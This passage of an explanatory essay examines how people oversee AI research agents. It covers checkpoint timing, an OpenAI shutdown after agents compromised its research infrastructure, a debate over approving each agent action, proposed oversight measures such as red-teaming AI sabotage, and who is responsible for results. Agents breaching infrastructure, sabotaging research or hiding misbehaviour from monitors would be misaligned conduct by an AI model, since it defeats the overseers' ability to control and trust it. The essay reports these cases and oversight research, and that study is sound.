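How far apart they should be depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose it goes off course λ times per hour on average, each check reveals this, and all the work since the mistake is wasted. If a check costs as much as *c* hours of agent work, then checking every *T* hours has a total cost of roughly

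*c*/*T* + λ*T*/2

per hour of agent work. The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the wasted work, because a mistake falls on average halfway between two checks. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/λ).

Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long computation should save its progress.

Suppose the agent goes off course once every 20 hours, and the researcher's time for a 15-minute check is worth as much as 2.5 hours of agent work. The best interval between checks is √(2 × 2.5 × 20) = 10 hours. If a new model goes off course only once every 80 hours, the best interval doubles to 20 hours. The researcher checks half as often, and half as much work is wasted. A supervisor may therefore be right to step back as her agents improve, contrary to the argument that a smaller role means weaker oversight.

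The formula assumes that she notices every mistake at a checkpoint. If she approves whatever the agent shows her, as most of the Greenfields analysts did, a checkpoint delays the agent without improving the work. The formula also assumes that a mistake only wastes time. Deleting the only copy of a dataset or releasing a model can do much more harm, so a supervisor needs a checkpoint just before such actions, however reliable the agent is.

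### Agents that stop to ask

Agents can also create their own checkpoints by stopping to ask when they are unsure. Because the agent chooses its next action, it can ask about that action first, even at a point nobody could have planned for. Anthropic recommends that developers train models to recognize their uncertainty and raise problems themselves.

This works only for mistakes the agent suspects it is making. In the invented session, the agent was confident that the old script had fixed the crash, so it had no reason to ask. Similarly, no agent had flagged the meaningless outputs that researchers found in Trehan and Chopra's project. An agent's questions are a useful addition to outside checks, but a supervisor who waits for the agent to ask will miss the errors it can't see.

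### A shutdown in July

People can also stop many agents at once. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs containers, the closed environments it uses in training. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them for weaknesses and extended its monitoring to cover more of them. Some other training resumed under stronger controls, while some remained paused. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply as teams adapted to the new environment.

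The event is evidence against the claim that agents no longer need much watching. It also shows that a company can keep control over its agents without approving what each one does, since OpenAI could stop a whole category of work when it had reason to. But OpenAI responded after the compromise, and the power to stop work is less useful when people lack good information about when to use it.

On 7 August, OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the training that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that used for other models rose by 17.2%. Researchers found other uses for the computers that made up for about 85% of the reduction, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. This isn't a failure if Astra was the only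 source of danger, but restricting one model may do little to slow research as a whole.

In the same report, OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully builds its own successors, an admission Fortune highlighted. OpenAI also says it can't assume that safety work will keep pace with its models' abilities.

### The case against requiring approval

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because it thinks such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and it wants developers to give users a reliable view of what agents are doing and simple ways to redirect them. Regulators, in its view, should check whether people can monitor agents and step in, without prescribing how they do it.

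The experiment with planted commands and the billion decisions a month both support the first part of this argument. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells agents and customers get more from them when they don't have to approve each step.

The argument is weaker outside software. Anthropic notes that people can test software, compare versions and review them before release. It expects the shift away from approving each action to be slower or take a different form where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Much research is like this. A supervisor may need days to find out whether an experiment answered the question, even if she can test in a minute whether the code runs.

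A rule that people must be "in a position to intervene" is also hard to enforce. A company could satisfy it by providing a stop button, even if nobody has time to press it. The rule would need a measure of whether people actually catch problems, as Chan and colleagues propose.

### Measuring oversight

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research, and these six are the most relevant to oversight.

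| Measure | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of oversight | Tell an AI to sabotage research in a test copy of the company's systems, and count how often the oversight catches it | Doesn't show whether agents would try this by themselves |
| Retrospectives | Track what share of AI-written code and analysis turns out to be defective at each level of oversight | Needs a system for tagging work and tracing defects |
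| Researchers' time | Use time-tracking software to measure hours spent on oversight | Privacy |
| High-stakes decisions | Ask staff how AI contributed to choices such as research priorities and releases | Relies on what staff report |
| Subversion incidents | Count real attempts by AI systems to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Needs an agreed definition and a way to detect attempts |
| Permission lists | List what agents may do, and with how much human approval | Shows what the rules allow, not what people do |

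Red-teaming would measure the catch rate, which is missing from Anthropic's monitoring figures. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of red-teaming as only low to moderate, because a company needs a realistic copy of its own research systems to run the test in. They say companies could start more easily with permission lists, time tracking and surveys about important decisions.

Tracking researchers' time would directly measure how much review each hour of agent work gets. If their agents work twice as many hours this year and the researchers still spend two hours on review, each agent-hour gets half as much attention. Time tracking can't show how well the researchers used those two hours, but a fall from two hours to ten minutes would be hard to explain without a decline in oversight.

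Retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap because they count the errors that got through, but they would also take the most work. Simply comparing defect rates could mislead, since people tend to review the riskiest work most carefully. Suppose defects turn up in 6% of closely reviewed changes and 3% of lightly reviewed ones. The closely reviewed changes had more defects because they were riskier, and without close review their rate might have been 12%. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which changes get a close review, at least among those where a mistake would do little harm.

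Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures because each has gaps. For example, a rise in subversion incidents may only mean that detection has improved, but that is less likely if the catch rate in red-teaming has stayed the same. They also think some results may be too sensitive to publish, and suggest sharing those with outside auditors or governments instead. Anthropic's plan for independent evaluators inside the company would be one way to do this, since Anthropic says they will report incidents as well as check its measurements.

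### Who answers for the result

Even perfect monitoring doesn't settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. An agent can't answer for its mistakes the way a person can. Its supervisor can, but she may not have chosen the step that caused the problem, known about it or had time to check it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where harm occurs but it seems unfair to blame anyone capable of taking the blame.

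*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026), a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, argues that scientists should be responsible for the work of the agents they use. It says agents can't be authors because no one can hold them morally responsible for their contributions, and it also rejects calling them "scientists". In its view, scientists who use agents have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions and concerns about the research.

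These duties make clear whom a journal or the public should ask, but they don't give supervisors time to carry them out. A scientist with 2.6 minutes for each agent-hour can sign a paper and still be unable to explain how the agent chose its sample. Disclosure also has limits, because people may leave out the agent's influence without meaning to deceive anyone. Most of the Greenfields analysts never mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

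One reply is that science has always worked partly on trust. The head of a large laboratory answers for its papers without watching every experiment, and relies on colleagues who understand their own part of the work and have reputations to lose. An agent's supervisor has no such colleague. She can still take responsibility for the process, for example by deciding which checks to run, when the agent must stop and what evidence she needs before she publishes. It is reasonable to hold her to this, because it takes hours rather than weeks. But the duty to oversee agents carefully should then limit how many she runs, and there is no evidence in the current figures that people choose the number with this in mind.

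### What scientists want to keep

In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a December 2026 survey of automated science, Guo, Di and colleagues expect AI to do most of the exploring, executing and optimizing, while people remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability. This prediction describes a good division of labour but leaves open whether people will have enough time and skill to do their part.

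*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, is based on interviews with 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many wanted agents to process large datasets, write code, document procedures and handle administration, which would free them for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas. They were more reluctant to let agents decide what to believe. Several check an AI's answers against the original publications because they don't trust its summaries, and some fear that a tool will find only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

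Ai2 sorted what the scientists said about trust into five categories: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Scientists may not be able to use even a correct answer if an agent reached it by opening confidential files or by a method that nobody can inspect. Ai2 also concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how agents carry them out and how people evaluate them. It suggests testing, for example, whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks evidence against its conclusion, or whether a coding agent opens files outside its task.

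Some interviewees worried about losing their own skills. An early-career biologist deliberately uses less AI while learning techniques to teach to future students. Another researcher doubted whether a correct result is good enough if the scientist has learned nothing from getting it. This matters for oversight because people learn to spot bad experiments largely by running experiments themselves. A laboratory that hands all its experiments to agents might see no harm this year, but in ten years it might have no one on staff who can tell when the agents are wrong.

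Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and Ai2 found its participants through a network from an earlier survey. Ai2 also builds AI tools for scientists and benefits from knowing what would make scientists trust them. The interviews are more useful as a list of what could go wrong than as a measure of opinion.

In *Does science need autonomous AI?* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor at Northwestern University's medical school, questions whether agents should have this much independence. Hosseini defines autonomous research tools as systems that design their own workflow and perform tasks independently. Such tools can change direction without asking anyone. Supporters say they speed up discoveries and lower costs. Hosseini replies that science improves people's lives only when it serves human values, which are hard to agree on and harder to build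 into a machine. Hosseini adds that when a tool's decisions are opaque, its results are difficult to trust or credit to anyone.

According to Yam News's summary of the essay, Hosseini also thinks the claimed savings leave out the work of developing and maintaining the tools, continually supervising them, checking their results and sorting through the large amount of poor or irrelevant output they produce. The savings also leave out the tools' effects on the environment. He concludes that science needs tools that help people do what they couldn't do alone and make research more rigorous and reproducible. He fears that autonomous tools would erode the human spirit of science and weaken its role in settling social conflicts, while mainly benefiting AI developers and whoever controls the infrastructure.

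His strongest point is about the hidden work of checking results. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts were quick to produce but would take one mathematician years to check by hand. Where a program can do the checking, as Lean does for formal proofs, most of that work disappears and the objection is much weaker. Where only a person can judge the results, making experiments easier to run may just shift the effort to reading about them.

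Hosseini's distinction between autonomous tools and tools that help people is harder to apply, because the same model can be either. In the Chan–Lam project, chemists steered GPT-5.4 between phases, so the model probably fits his description of a tool that helps people do what they couldn't do alone. If the chemists had written one prompt and come back three months later, the model would have been an autonomous tool doing the kind of science he thinks nobody needs.
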